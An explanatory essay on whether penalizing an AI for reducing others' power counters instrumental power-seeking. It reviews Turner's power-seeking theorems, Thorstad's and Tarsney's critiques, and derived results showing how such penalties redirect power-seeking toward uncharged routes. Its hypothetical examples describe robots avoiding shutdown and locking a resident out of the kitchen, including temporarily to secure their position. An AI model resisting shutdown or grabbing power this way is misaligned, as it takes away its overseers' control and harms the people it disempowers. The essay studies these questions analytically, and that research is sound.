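# Whether penalizing reductions in others' power counteracts instrumental power-seeking

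## The proposal and the argument for it

A power-loss penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI system's reward when other agents, human or artificial, have less power than they did in some reference situation. Power here means the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. The penalty is one proposed remedy for instrumental power-seeking, the tendency of goal-directed systems to gain or keep power because it helps them achieve some other goal.

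The argument for the penalty is that if an AI gains power mainly by taking it from others, penalizing their losses in effect penalizes its gains. A large enough penalty should then make those gains not worth pursuing. This argument can fail if some gains take nothing from others, if the formula for others' power misses a loss, or if the AI finds a gain worth the penalty. In those cases, the penalty could leave power-seeking unchanged or steer the AI towards gains that aren't penalized.

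### Rewards, values and optimal policies

The proposal comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards which actions to take. The standard model of a task in this field is the Markov decision process. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) defines this process as having a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor, γ, which sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

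For example, a household robot in the hall of a flat could walk to the kitchen and wash dishes, walk to the laundry room and fold clothes, or walk to its dock, where the resident switches it off. Off is a terminal state, which the robot never leaves and where it gets no further reward. Its designers might give it a reward of 1 for every step of dishwashing, nothing for laundry, and a single reward of 3 for docking. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later, so washing dishes for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, compared with 3 for docking. With γ = 0.5, the dishes are worth only 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2, so docking is the better choice.

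A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of discounted rewards from that state onwards, and an optimal policy makes this value as high as possible in every state. In the flat, the optimal policy goes to the kitchen at γ = 0.9 and to the dock at γ = 0.5. A trained policy is the policy that a learning process produces, and it may not be optimal. A robot that never tried the kitchen during training might go to the dock every time, even at γ = 0.9.

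### Why most goals favour power

If the designers reward the robot for folding clothes or watering the plants in the hall instead of washing dishes, it still has to keep away from the dock at γ = 0.9. Shutdown is the best choice only if the reward for docking is high or the future is steeply discounted. Staying on helps with nearly every task the designers might set, although none of those tasks includes staying on as a goal.

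Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show tendencies of this kind "unless explicitly counteracted". His *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a chess-playing robot, which would rate being shut down very low because it could then play no more games. Space, time, free energy and matter help with almost any goal, including chess, and the goal of winning at chess gives no weight to the people who lose those resources.

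*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation and acquiring resources. He adds that an agent without the technology to gather resources easily may not find them worth the effort, and that a late starter among equally powerful rivals may find none left to take.

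Bostrom argues that even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep using more resources after making them, to check the count repeatedly. Each check would add a little less certainty than the last, but the agent could continue without limit if using the resources had no relevant downside for it. A penalty for taking resources from others would supply that downside. Since the value of each further check shrinks towards zero, even a small penalty would eventually outweigh it, and the agent would stop checking.

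### The penalty and its ancestry

In its general form, the penalty changes the reward at each step as follows:

penalized reward = R − λ × Σᵢ max(0, Bᵢ − Pᵢ)

R is the reward for the task. Pᵢ is the measured power of another agent i, which is the chosen formula's estimate of that agent's ability to achieve goals. Bᵢ is the baseline for that power, and the sum runs over all the other agents. The penalty weight λ converts lost power into units of the AI's reward. Because of the maximum with zero, the AI loses reward when an agent's power drops below the baseline but gains none for raising it above. The general form doesn't specify how to calculate power or which baseline to use.

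Suppose the resident of the flat keeps coming into the kitchen, and the interruptions cut the robot's reward from 1 to 0.5 per step. If the robot locks the door, it earns the full 1, but the resident can no longer cook or fetch water, and the resident's measured power falls from a baseline of 0.8 to 0.5. Without a penalty, locking the door is optimal. At λ = 1, locking is still optimal, since the robot earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 per step with the door locked and 0.5 with it open. At λ = 2, the robot earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 per step with the door locked, so the optimal policy leaves it open.

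Penalties of this kind come from research on side effects. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and so knocks over a vase in its path. The designers can add a penalty for knocking over that vase, but they cannot list every comparable disruption in advance, which is why one might penalize impact in general. Armstrong and Levinstein's *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) gives an early general formula, U = u − μR, where u is the AI's active goal, R is the size of its impact (not the task reward), and μ is the importance of low impact relative to the goal.

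Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, then separated the choice of baseline in the impact term from the choice of how to measure deviation from it. The measure can count every change or only decreases. A power-loss penalty counts only decreases, an option they call the truncated difference.

Most of this research measured the AI's own abilities, not other people's. Krakovna and colleagues measured the average drop in the AI's ability to reach each possible state. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner (2022) presents in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, penalizes the AI for changing its ability to pursue a set of other goals. The hope is that an AI that can still pursue many goals can also pursue the right one after people correct it. The dissertation also contains theorems on why power-seeking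 is often optimal, and Turner states that it offers no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

Daniel Filan, the host of the podcast AXRP, asked Turner why one would measure a robot's abilities when the owner seems to be the one who loses something if the robot breaks a vase. Turner replied that convenience was a big part of the reason, because designers know which actions a robot can take, while a person's range of actions is hard to quantify. Heitzig and Potham (2026) draw the same contrast in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, where they distinguish their work from impact measures, which take the agent's perspective and do not measure human capability. They go beyond a penalty and give the AI the objective of increasing human power, which they measure as people's capability to attain many possible goals. Their AI needs no beliefs about which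 of those goals people have, and a power-loss penalty could share that advantage.

Penalizing an AI for what others lose also differs from penalizing it for what it gains. Amodei and colleagues discussed both ideas. As an example of penalizing influence, they suggested keeping a cleaning robot from taking water near delicate electronics, even when it doesn't plan to pour any out. They noted that a crude version could backfire, since a robot might destroy a vase to remove its option of breaking it later. Separately, they argued that designers' real concern is harm to other agents' interests, and that nobody needs to prevent a side effect that everyone likes.

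A power-loss penalty applies when an AI reduces others' power, rather than when it increases its own. A robot gains power if it learns to wash dishes twice as fast or collects discarded batteries. A penalty on the AI's own power would penalize both, but a power-loss penalty would not, as long as nobody else is worse off. The AI can therefore become more useful without penalty, but it can also become more powerful.

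The closest precedent is a reward function in the paper by Alamdari and colleagues. When the AI finishes its task, the function adds a term based on min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where V(s₀) is the reward that others can expect from the initial state and V(s′) is the reward they can expect from the state the AI leaves behind. This minimum equals V(s₀) − max(0, V(s₀) − V(s′)), a fixed amount minus any shortfall, so it has the same form as the power-loss penalty with the initial state as the baseline. However, V measures others' expected reward, which approximates their power only if the designers average it over many possible goals.

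### Six premises

Adding a penalty can have three results. It neutralizes the tendency to seek power if power-seeking is no longer optimal for most goals, as when the robot opens the kitchen door and puts up with interruptions. It redirects the tendency if power-seeking stays optimal for most goals but shifts to gains that the penalty does not cover, as when the robot opens the door but starts hoarding batteries that nobody else can use. It leaves the tendency unchanged if the AI's best course is still to seek power exactly as before, as when the robot locks the door and accepts the penalty, or locks it and the formula measures no loss.

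The argument that a penalty neutralizes power-seeking needs six premises:

1. Most goals favour gaining power.
2. An AI's gains in power reduce the power of others.
3. The measure registers the reduction.
4. The charge outweighs the gain.
5. No uncharged route to power serves the AI's goal as well.
6. Trained systems respond to the charge as optimal ones would.

Therefore, the penalty neutralizes power-seeking.

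The words "as well" in the fifth premise need a strict reading. Hoarding batteries may be a much worse way to get the dishes done than locking the door. But once the penalty makes locking the door not worthwhile, hoarding only has to beat going without extra power. The argument therefore works only if no unpenalized way of gaining power beats going without extra power, at least for most goals.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved versions of the claim that most goals favour power. Their results apply to optimal policies in many environments, including many in which the agent can be shut down. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad challenges the appeal to instrumental convergence in leading arguments about AI risk. If Thorstad is right, the penalty may have less power-seeking to counteract than its supporters think.

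The step from the AI's gain to others' loss is weaker. Arguments for instrumental convergence concern what helps the agent and do not show that anyone else is worse off. Extrapolating from their theorems, Turner and colleagues conjectured that an optimal agent that discounts the future very little will tend to gather resources as a way of gaining power, "to the detriment of any other agents". In the same discussion, they wrote that they did not yet formally understand if, when or why policies that seek POWER, their formal measure of an agent's power, tend to disempower others. Their theorems compare one agent's options in different states and contain no term for anyone else's power.

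The informal case for the conjecture is that resources are scarce. Turner argues in the dissertation that AI systems with badly specified objectives will therefore compete with people for them. Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, calls the pattern power-scarcity and proves a related result for games in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The players' interests conflict by construction in such games, so the result does not show how often an AI's gains hurt people whose goals merely differ from its own.

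Turner and colleagues offered their conjecture as a warning, but the case for the penalty depends on it. The more reliably power-seeking harms others, the more reliably a penalty on that harm will apply to it. An AI that could gain a great deal of power without reducing anyone else's would be less of an immediate threat to them, but the penalty would not restrain it.

Designers can partly control whether the measure detects a loss of others' power and whether the penalty is large enough. Armstrong and Levinstein, for instance, proposed capping the reward for the task but not the penalty, so that no gain could outweigh the penalty for an unlimited impact. Designers have less control over which routes the agent can take without penalty, since that depends on the environment as well as the formula.

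Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal in complex environments, even when they outperform people. They still expect their key conclusions to generalize, because the field works to bring learned policies closer to optimality. Until then, a trained system may never discover a power-seeking action that would be optimal without the penalty, and it may also take one that the penalty has made suboptimal.

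## What the power-seeking theorems prove

The first premise of the argument for the penalty is that most goals favour gaining power. To prove a version of this premise, Turner and colleagues needed a way to measure an agent's power and a way to count goals. They worked with Markov decision processes in which the reward depends only on the agent's current state.

### POWER

Their measure, POWER, gives each state s a number that depends on the discount factor γ:

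POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R is a reward function drawn at random from some distribution, and E is the average over that distribution. V*(s, γ) is the optimal value of s, which is its value under an optimal policy for R. A high optimal value means that the agent can achieve the goal given by R from s, so a high average means that it can achieve a wide range of goals from there.

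The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect the reward for being there. The remaining rewards start one step later and have weights γ, γ², …, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). That sum grows without limit as γ approaches 1, so the formula multiplies by its inverse, (1 − γ)/γ, to turn the total into an average per step.

In the fork example, a robot can shut down, or it can stay on and then settle permanently in one of k end states. With k = 3, these might be the kitchen, the laundry room and the study. Shutdown is also an end state, and it can have a reward at every later step, which represents how well things go for the robot's goal while the robot is off. If each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1, then shutdown has a POWER of 1/2, because the robot gets the same reward forever and that reward averages 1/2. A robot that stays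 on can pick the best of k rewards. The highest of k such numbers averages k/(k + 1), so staying on has a POWER of 3/4 when k = 3.

These figures depend on the distribution. If it contains only a reward function that gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, shutdown has a POWER of 1 and staying on has a POWER of 0. POWER also assumes that the agent knows the best policy. Somebody who buys a lottery ticket could in principle pick the winning one, so their POWER is calculated as if they knew which one to pick. For agents with limited knowledge, Turner and colleagues suggest a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about.

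### Orbits and the meaning of "most"

Since some distributions favour shutdown, the theorems compare each reward function with its own rearrangements. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all reward functions that result from reassigning its rewards among the states. Suppose the four end states of the fork have rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. There are 24 ways to assign these rewards to the end states. Shutdown gets the 0.8 in 6 of them, so staying on is optimal in the other 18 if the robot cares only about its long-run average reward.

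Turner and colleagues say that most reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit (the set of a reward function's rearrangements), at least as many members strictly favour the first option as strictly favour the second. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since an even split satisfies it. The claim covers every orbit, including that of a reward function written to make the robot shut down. That function favours shutdown, but at least as many members of its orbit favour the alternative as favour shutdown.

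### The swap argument

Proposition 6.9 states that keeping options open tends to be optimal and tends to lead to more POWER. Turner and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room, or shut down. Each room has an entrance and two further states, and the agent can never leave once inside. It can stay indefinitely in either further state of the right-hand room, but in only one of those in the left-hand room, and if it visits the other it has to go back on the next step. The right-hand room therefore has a counterpart to every path through the left-hand room, plus a path with no counterpart on the left.

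The proof pairs up reward functions:

1. Suppose a reward function R makes going left strictly better than going right.
2. Swap the reward of every state on the left with the reward of its counterpart on the right, and call the result R′.
3. Under R′, the right-hand room offers everything that the left-hand room offered under R, so going right is now worth at least as much as going left was.
4. Under R′, the left-hand room offers only what its counterpart paths on the right offered under R, so going left is now worth no more than going right was.
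5. Going right is therefore strictly better under R′.

R and R′ belong to the same orbit, and swapping the rewards back turns R′ into R, so no two reward functions share a partner. The members of an orbit that favour going left therefore cannot outnumber those that favour going right. Those that favour going right can be in the majority, because the right-hand room has an extra path. This holds at every discount factor.

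The argument needs an exact copy, though, and even the fork does not provide one. Shutting down takes one step, but reaching the kitchen takes two, and the robot collects a reward for the state in between. With k = 3, staying on is better if the reward for shutdown is below (1 − γ) times the in-between reward plus γ times the best of the three end rewards. Because the shutdown reward is uniform between 0 and 1, the probability that it falls below a given value in that range equals that value. The probability that staying on is optimal is therefore the average of that sum, (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, or 1/2 + γ/4. At γ = 0, the robot looks only one step ahead and the probability is 1/2, so it has no tendency either way. The probability is 0.725 at γ = 0.9 and approaches 3/4 as γ approaches 1.

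### Agents that maximize average reward

Theorem 6.13 applies to agents that maximize their average reward over an unlimited future, which avoids the problem of in-between states. Such an agent's average reward depends only on the share of its time that it ends up spending in each state. A robot that settles in the kitchen spends all its time there, and one that alternates forever between two rooms spends half its time in each.

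The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If one set contains a copy of the other with the states relabelled, and neither set shares states with the remaining patterns that could be worth choosing, then for most reward functions an optimal policy ends up in the larger set. The routes to the two sets no longer have to match.

Corollary 6.14 applies this to any single state in which an agent could stay forever. If the agent can also reach other such states, policies that maximize average reward tend to end up somewhere else, though they may still pass through the first state. For example, a robot that could idle in the middle of a room may cross the middle but will tend not to stay there. Shutdown is different because the robot cannot leave it, so a robot that ends up elsewhere must never have entered it.

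Turner and colleagues use the video game Pac-Man as an illustration. They keep its rules but drop its usual score and allow any reward function over its states. In the position they consider, if the player goes left, a ghost kills it and the game stays on the "game over" screen forever. The player can still reach thousands of long-run patterns by going in the other directions. The corollary proves that average-reward policies tend not to go left, even though most reward functions look nothing like the real score.

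In the fork, an agent that maximizes average reward stays on unless shutdown has the highest of the k + 1 end rewards. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest, so staying on is optimal with probability k/(k + 1). This is 1/2 for k = 1, 3/4 for k = 3 and 9/10 for k = 9. The POWER of staying on happens to equal the same fraction, but only POWER depends on the scale of the rewards. With k = 3, making all rewards ten times as large would raise POWER from 3/4 to 7.5 and leave the probability at 3/4.

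### What the results do not cover

Turning a count of reward functions into a probability requires an assumption about how likely each one is. The fork example assumes that every state's reward is drawn from the same distribution, but designers don't choose rewards that way. If they succeed nine times out of ten in giving shutdown the highest reward, staying on is optimal only one time in ten, even though it is optimal under 18 of the 24 rearrangements. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that people may be more likely to specify some members of an orbit than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. They also state that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent AI agents will seek power.

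The theorems also depend on the structure of the environment. They need one set of options to contain an exact copy of another, which irregular randomness can prevent. When two actions lead to overlapping options, the action with more POWER may be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues constructed, going north leads to a POWER of 3/4 and going north-east to a POWER of 2/3, yet north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3. POWER depends on the average size of the rewards within reach, while the probability depends on how often an action is best. This mismatch cannot arise when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other.

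The theorems describe a single agent that sees the whole state and acts optimally. They treat other agents, such as the ghosts in Pac-Man, as part of the environment's fixed rules. A follow-up paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, shows that many decision-makers that do not act optimally also tend to seek power.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that results of this kind give little support to fears of catastrophe. Such fears require that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would help them. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

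According to the theorems, optimal agents tend to keep their options open and avoid shutdown. Thorstad points out that the argument for catastrophe depends on a different claim. An agent with high POWER is well placed to achieve its goals, which could include benefiting humanity or saving the whales. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

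This objection does little to show that a penalty is unnecessary. An owner would want to prevent a robot from locking them out of the kitchen, even though being locked out is not a catastrophe.

Another objection is to how the theorems count options. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave it, and each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. In the fork, replacing shutdown with 97 such states would cut the probability that staying on is optimal from 3/4 to 3/100.

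If agents would enter Dreamland, designers have an easy way to keep them harmless. The more natural reply is that a sophisticated agent would see that the Dreamland states are much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. Both answers weaken the case for a penalty, the first because designers have a simpler remedy and the second because counting states exaggerates the problem.

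This objection weakens the informal argument less than it weakens the count. A robot can't wash dishes in Dreamland or while switched off, however many states the model gives each option. This supports the first premise for the kinds of tasks people actually give robots, but not for every possible reward function.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. In the two-room environment, he considers an agent that values shutdown at 3, two states on the left at 2 each, two states on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swapped values with one of the states on the right, the agent would go right, but that matters only if slightly different training could easily have produced the swap, which Thorstad doubts. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at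 −100, and he finds it implausible that a different upbringing would have swapped those values. Adding blackmail and murder creates many more rearrangements that favour crime, but it barely changes the chance that he will commit a crime.

In his earlier paper, Thorstad made a related complaint, which he called designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who build the agent, but the practical question is what will happen given those people's choices. He also objected that such models describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to take account of the reasons against it.

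The objection about rearrangements weakens the case for needing a penalty more than the others do. The better designers are at giving systems the goals they intend, the less power-seeking there is to counteract. But Thorstad offers only limited evidence that designers are good at this. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. Its answer is good evidence that it can recognize those reasons, but weaker evidence that it would act on them during a long task. A penalty is meant for cases where designers are unsure whether they gave the system the goal they intended, and it doesn't require them to know what goal the system ended up with.

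### How much of the claim can be saved

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) concedes the published critique that the power-seeking theorems look general only because of what they assume about the distribution of rewards. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much still holds when the assumptions are as weak as possible. He drops discounted rewards and considers agents that make a finite series of choices and care only about the final outcome. Their goals come from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules none of them out, and gives no weight to agents that are indifferent between all outcomes.

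Tarsney defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. He proves that if one option offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the range widens in every direction, as it might with more money or computing power, the agent is practically certain to choose the wider range. He treats survival as an example of a wider range, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it had been destroyed.

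But most real choices close off some possibilities and open others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that is happy with every outcome but one prefers the first option, which gives it a chance of 1 of being satisfied instead of 5/6. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 instead of 1/3. The option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on which type of goal is more common.

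The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. An agent with almost any goals would have little reason to prefer anything else to the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI systems with a good chance of near-absolute power than about systems in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and costly. The case for a penalty is therefore strongest for the most capable systems. Even for those systems, he does not argue that the goals of real AI will be anything like random.

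### Rewards are not goals

Turner has since warned against treating a reward function as the goal of the system trained with it. The theorems concern optimal policies, which maximize reward by definition, but in training, reward is a signal that changes the system, making whatever led to the reward more likely in future. A robot rewarded for tidying might come to aim at tidy rooms, or at something else that usually accompanied the reward, without aiming at the reward itself.

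This view is controversial. A question on the forum LessWrong, *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, cites Turner's argument that reward becomes a system's target only under conditions too narrow to apply to increasingly powerful AI. It also cites the writer gwern's reply that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

If Turner is right, counting reward functions is not a way to count the goals that trained systems are likely to have, so the theorems are weaker evidence that designers need a penalty. His warning also applies to the penalty itself, because designers would add it to the reward, and a system trained on that reward might not end up with the goal of avoiding reductions in others' power.

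## What a penalty does to the theorems

Suppose that a trained system does pursue the reward its designers give it, including the penalty. The swap argument behind the theorems offers a way to check whether most goals would still favour power once the penalty applies. A few lines of algebra extend the argument to penalized rewards. These extensions follow easily from the published proof, but they are not themselves published theorems.

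### The penalty as a fixed charge

If the baselines never change, and each agent's measured power depends only on the current state, then the penalty subtracts a fixed amount for each state. In the flat, at λ = 2, this amount is 0.6 per step when the kitchen door is locked and zero when it is open, whether the robot's task is washing dishes or baking bread. Because the amounts differ, the kitchen with the door locked and the kitchen with the door open are two different states.

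Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for every reward function, so the theorems also hold for the single reward function formed by subtracting the penalty from the task reward. But rearranging this combined reward moves the penalties along with the task rewards. Some of the rearranged versions would penalize the robot for folding clothes with every door open but not for locking the resident out. No designer who adds a penalty for power loss would choose such a reward. It is more informative to count only the rearrangements that move the task rewards and leave each penalty attached to its state.

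Under this count, the swap argument still works if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller set in which no state has a higher penalty than its counterpart. In the two-room environment, the proof is the same as before, except that the swap moves only the task rewards. After the swap, the right-hand room offers what the left-hand room offered before, with penalties no higher, and the left-hand room offers at most what the right-hand room offered before, with penalties no lower. So for any discount factor, if going left was strictly better before the swap, going right is strictly better after it.

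### Equal charges on both sets of options

If the penalty is the same for each state and its counterpart, the swap argument still holds without changes. For example, if the resident loses the same amount of measured power whichever of the two rooms the robot occupies, the penalty makes both rooms equally less attractive and doesn't change the robot's choice between them.

Shutdown and staying on can also carry equal charges. Suppose the robot has jammed the kitchen door shut for good. The resident's measured power stays at 0.5 whether the robot carries on or switches off, and a penalty with a fixed baseline subtracts 0.6 per step in both cases. Subtracting the same number from every option changes no decision. The penalty may have given the robot a reason not to jam the door, but once the loss is permanent, it gives the robot no reason to accept shutdown. (If people depend on the robot, shutdown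 could even carry the higher charge.)

### A charge on the larger set only

The argument fails if the penalty applies to every way of staying on but not to shutdown. In the fork example with three end states, suppose the robot maximizes its average reward and the task rewards are 0.8 for shutdown, 0.6 for the kitchen, 0.4 for the laundry room and 0.2 for the study, so the robot shuts down. Without a penalty, swapping the rewards for shutdown and the kitchen would make the robot go to the kitchen. With a penalty of 1 per step in each room, the kitchen's reward after the swap is 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, while shutdown's is 0.6. The robot shuts down both before and after the swap, so the swap no longer pairs a reward function that makes shutdown optimal with one that makes staying on optimal.

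*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives a general condition that explains the failure. Its theorems apply to a restricted set of reward functions only if every swap they use produces another function in the set. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every room has a penalty of 1, the total for shutdown lies between 0 and 1, and the total for each room lies between −1 and 0. If shutdown's total is 0.8, swapping it with the kitchen's would give the kitchen 0.8, which no function in the set does. Tarsney's version also fails to apply, because penalizing only some outcomes violates his assumption that the distribution of goals treats all outcomes alike.

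With a fixed penalty and no limit on the task reward, it is false that most reward functions favour staying on, and also false that most favour shutdown. With a penalty of 1, shutdown is optimal in all 24 arrangements of the task rewards 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. If the task rewards are instead 80, 60, 40 and 20, the same penalty changes none of the optimal choices, and staying on is optimal in 18 of the 24 arrangements. Turner and colleagues' definition of "most" requires the inequality to hold in every orbit, so each example rules out one of the two claims.

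If the task reward is bounded and the penalty is at least as large as the whole range of possible task rewards, no penalized end state can be worth more than shutdown, and the tendency to stay on disappears. This follows from comparing the rewards and penalties directly and doesn't depend on the theorems. Smaller penalties give intermediate results, which also depend on how much the robot discounts the future.

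### Uncharged ways of staying on

Now suppose that h of the k end states have no penalty. For any task reward that makes shutdown strictly the best option after penalties are subtracted, swapping the rewards for shutdown and one of the unpenalized end states makes staying on better for the robot. Neither state has a penalty, so the swap works exactly as it would if no states were penalized.

There are h such swaps, one for each unpenalized end state, and each produces a different reward function. No two reward functions that favour shutdown can produce the same result, because we can tell from the best end state afterwards which swap was made, and then undo it. Each orbit therefore contains at least h reward functions that favour staying on for every one that favours shutdown. Leaving ties aside, the share that favours staying on is at least h/(h + 1), however large the penalty weight is.

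This counting method comes from *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers*, which applies it to a simplified game of Pac-Man with three endings. The player can die to a ghost, reach a cherry or reach an apple. For every way of valuing the endings that puts death first, swapping the values of death and the cherry puts the cherry first, and swapping the values of death and the apple puts the apple first. Valuations that favor survival therefore outnumber those that favor death by at least two to one.

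If the penalty is at least as large as the reward range, the lower bound becomes exact. The penalized end states can no longer be better than shutdown, so only shutdown and the h unpenalized end states can be optimal. With random rewards as in the original fork, staying on is therefore optimal with probability h/(h + 1), compared with k/(k + 1) without a penalty. The figures for 99 end states are as follows.

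| Uncharged end states | Probability that staying on is optimal |
|---|---|
| 99 (no penalty) | 0.99 |
| 49 | 0.98 |
| 9 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 |

Penalizing 90 of the 99 end states in which the robot stays on lowers the probability that it avoids shutdown by only 0.09, while penalizing the remaining nine lowers it by another 0.90. A penalty that covers nine tenths of the ways to stay on is therefore far less than nine tenths effective at making the robot accept shutdown.

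These figures depend on how the model divides the world into states, which is the weakness Thorstad exposed with Dreamland. If the nine uncharged end states are spots in the same garden, and the robot values them all alike, perhaps they should count as one, which would lower the probability from 0.90 to 0.50. Whether there are any uncharged end states depends less on such choices, and one is enough for at least half of the reward functions in each orbit, ties aside, to favour staying on.

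### One-time charges

So far, the penalty has applied at every step the robot spends in a penalized state. Some penalties apply only once. If the baseline is each person's power one step earlier, for example, the robot is penalized when it locks the door but not afterwards, because the resident's power is low but no longer falling.

A one-time penalty has no effect on an agent that maximizes its average reward over an unlimited future. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per step with the door locked and 0.5 with it open, and locking the door incurs a one-time penalty of 1,000. After T steps, its average reward with the door locked is 1 − 1,000/T, which reaches 0.5 after 2,000 steps and approaches 1 as T grows. Locking the door is therefore optimal, and would be even with a penalty of a billion. In the fork with 99 end states, a one-time penalty on every end state would leave the probability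 of staying on at 0.99, while a large enough penalty at every step would reduce it to zero.

A penalty that the agent incurs before it settles into its long-run pattern doesn't affect its average reward, just as the rewards for in-between states don't in Theorem 6.13. The same is true of penalties for temporary losses of power. A robot could lock the resident out for a year, use that time to secure its position, and then unlock the door for good. Its average reward would be the same as if it had reached that position without locking anyone out.

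An agent that discounts the future, or whose task ends at a set time, gives weight to a one-time penalty. But the theorem about average reward applies to many environments that lack the exact symmetry required by the results for discounted rewards. Where that theorem is the reason to expect power-seeking, a one-time penalty does nothing to counteract it.

### Related published results

No published theorem appears to cover power-seeking under a penalty for reducing other agents' power. The nearest parallel to the fork with unpenalized end states is in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023), which assumes that training gives an agent some goal for which its behaviour in training was optimal. Many goals can meet this condition. In the video game CoinRun, an agent that trains only on levels with a coin at the far end may learn to go for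 the coin or for the end of the level. Training constrains the rewards only for states that the agent visited.

Krakovna and Kramar then consider a new situation in which the agent can shut down or carry on, and cannot reach any state it visited in training. They keep the rewards for the training states fixed and rearrange the others. Suppose the agent can reach n states to which it can keep returning, and discounts the future so little that its expected discounted number of visits to each exceeds one. They prove that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals consistent with training then favour avoiding shutdown, the same fraction as in the fork with n in place of h. Fixing the training rewards does not weaken the tendency, because the rewards for shutdown and its alternatives can all still be rearranged.

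Krakovna and Kramar's result also suggests that treating the penalty as fixed overstates its effect. A penalty applied only during training constrains the agent's goal only in the states the agent visits during training. Even if the designers would have wanted to penalize all n states in a new situation, the theorem would still give n/(n + 1). But the theorem assumes that the agent's goal is picked at random from those consistent with the training, which they list as a simplifying assumption. An agent that learned the penalty as a general rule would apply it in new situations too.

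Another result shows that a penalty's effect depends heavily on whose power it protects. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) study an AI that has to act before it knows its true reward function, which a person reveals with probability p at each step. They prove that the AI can find its best policy for the waiting period by maximizing the expected value of the true reward, minus a penalty. The penalty is p/(1 − p) times the shortfall in the AI's own ability to optimize the possible reward functions, compared with a baseline policy such as doing nothing. That multiplier is 1/9 at p = 0.1 and 1 at p = 0.5.

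This penalty can go below zero, so the AI gains reward whenever its ability rises above the baseline. If the expected reward is the same in every state, its best policy is to gain as much POWER as possible for when it learns the true reward function. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli warn that this may be a bad idea in some environments, since the AI may prevent people from correcting it. A penalty for lost power can therefore encourage power-seeking if it applies to the AI's own power.

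### Neutralizing and redirecting

Without a penalty, the robot in the fork ends up in one of the 90 chargeable end states with probability 0.90. A charge as large as the reward range reduces that probability to zero. In nine tenths of the cases where the robot would have chosen a chargeable state, its next-best option is one of the nine uncharged end states, and in the other tenth it is shutdown. Of the original 0.90, the penalty therefore redirects 0.81 to uncharged ways of staying on and neutralizes 0.09 by turning it into shutdown.

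In this example, the penalty makes the robot avoid the 90 end states that reduce others' measured power, but it doesn't reduce what the robot is able to do. If POWER is calculated from the task rewards alone, staying on still has a POWER of 0.99, because the robot can still reach all 99 end states.

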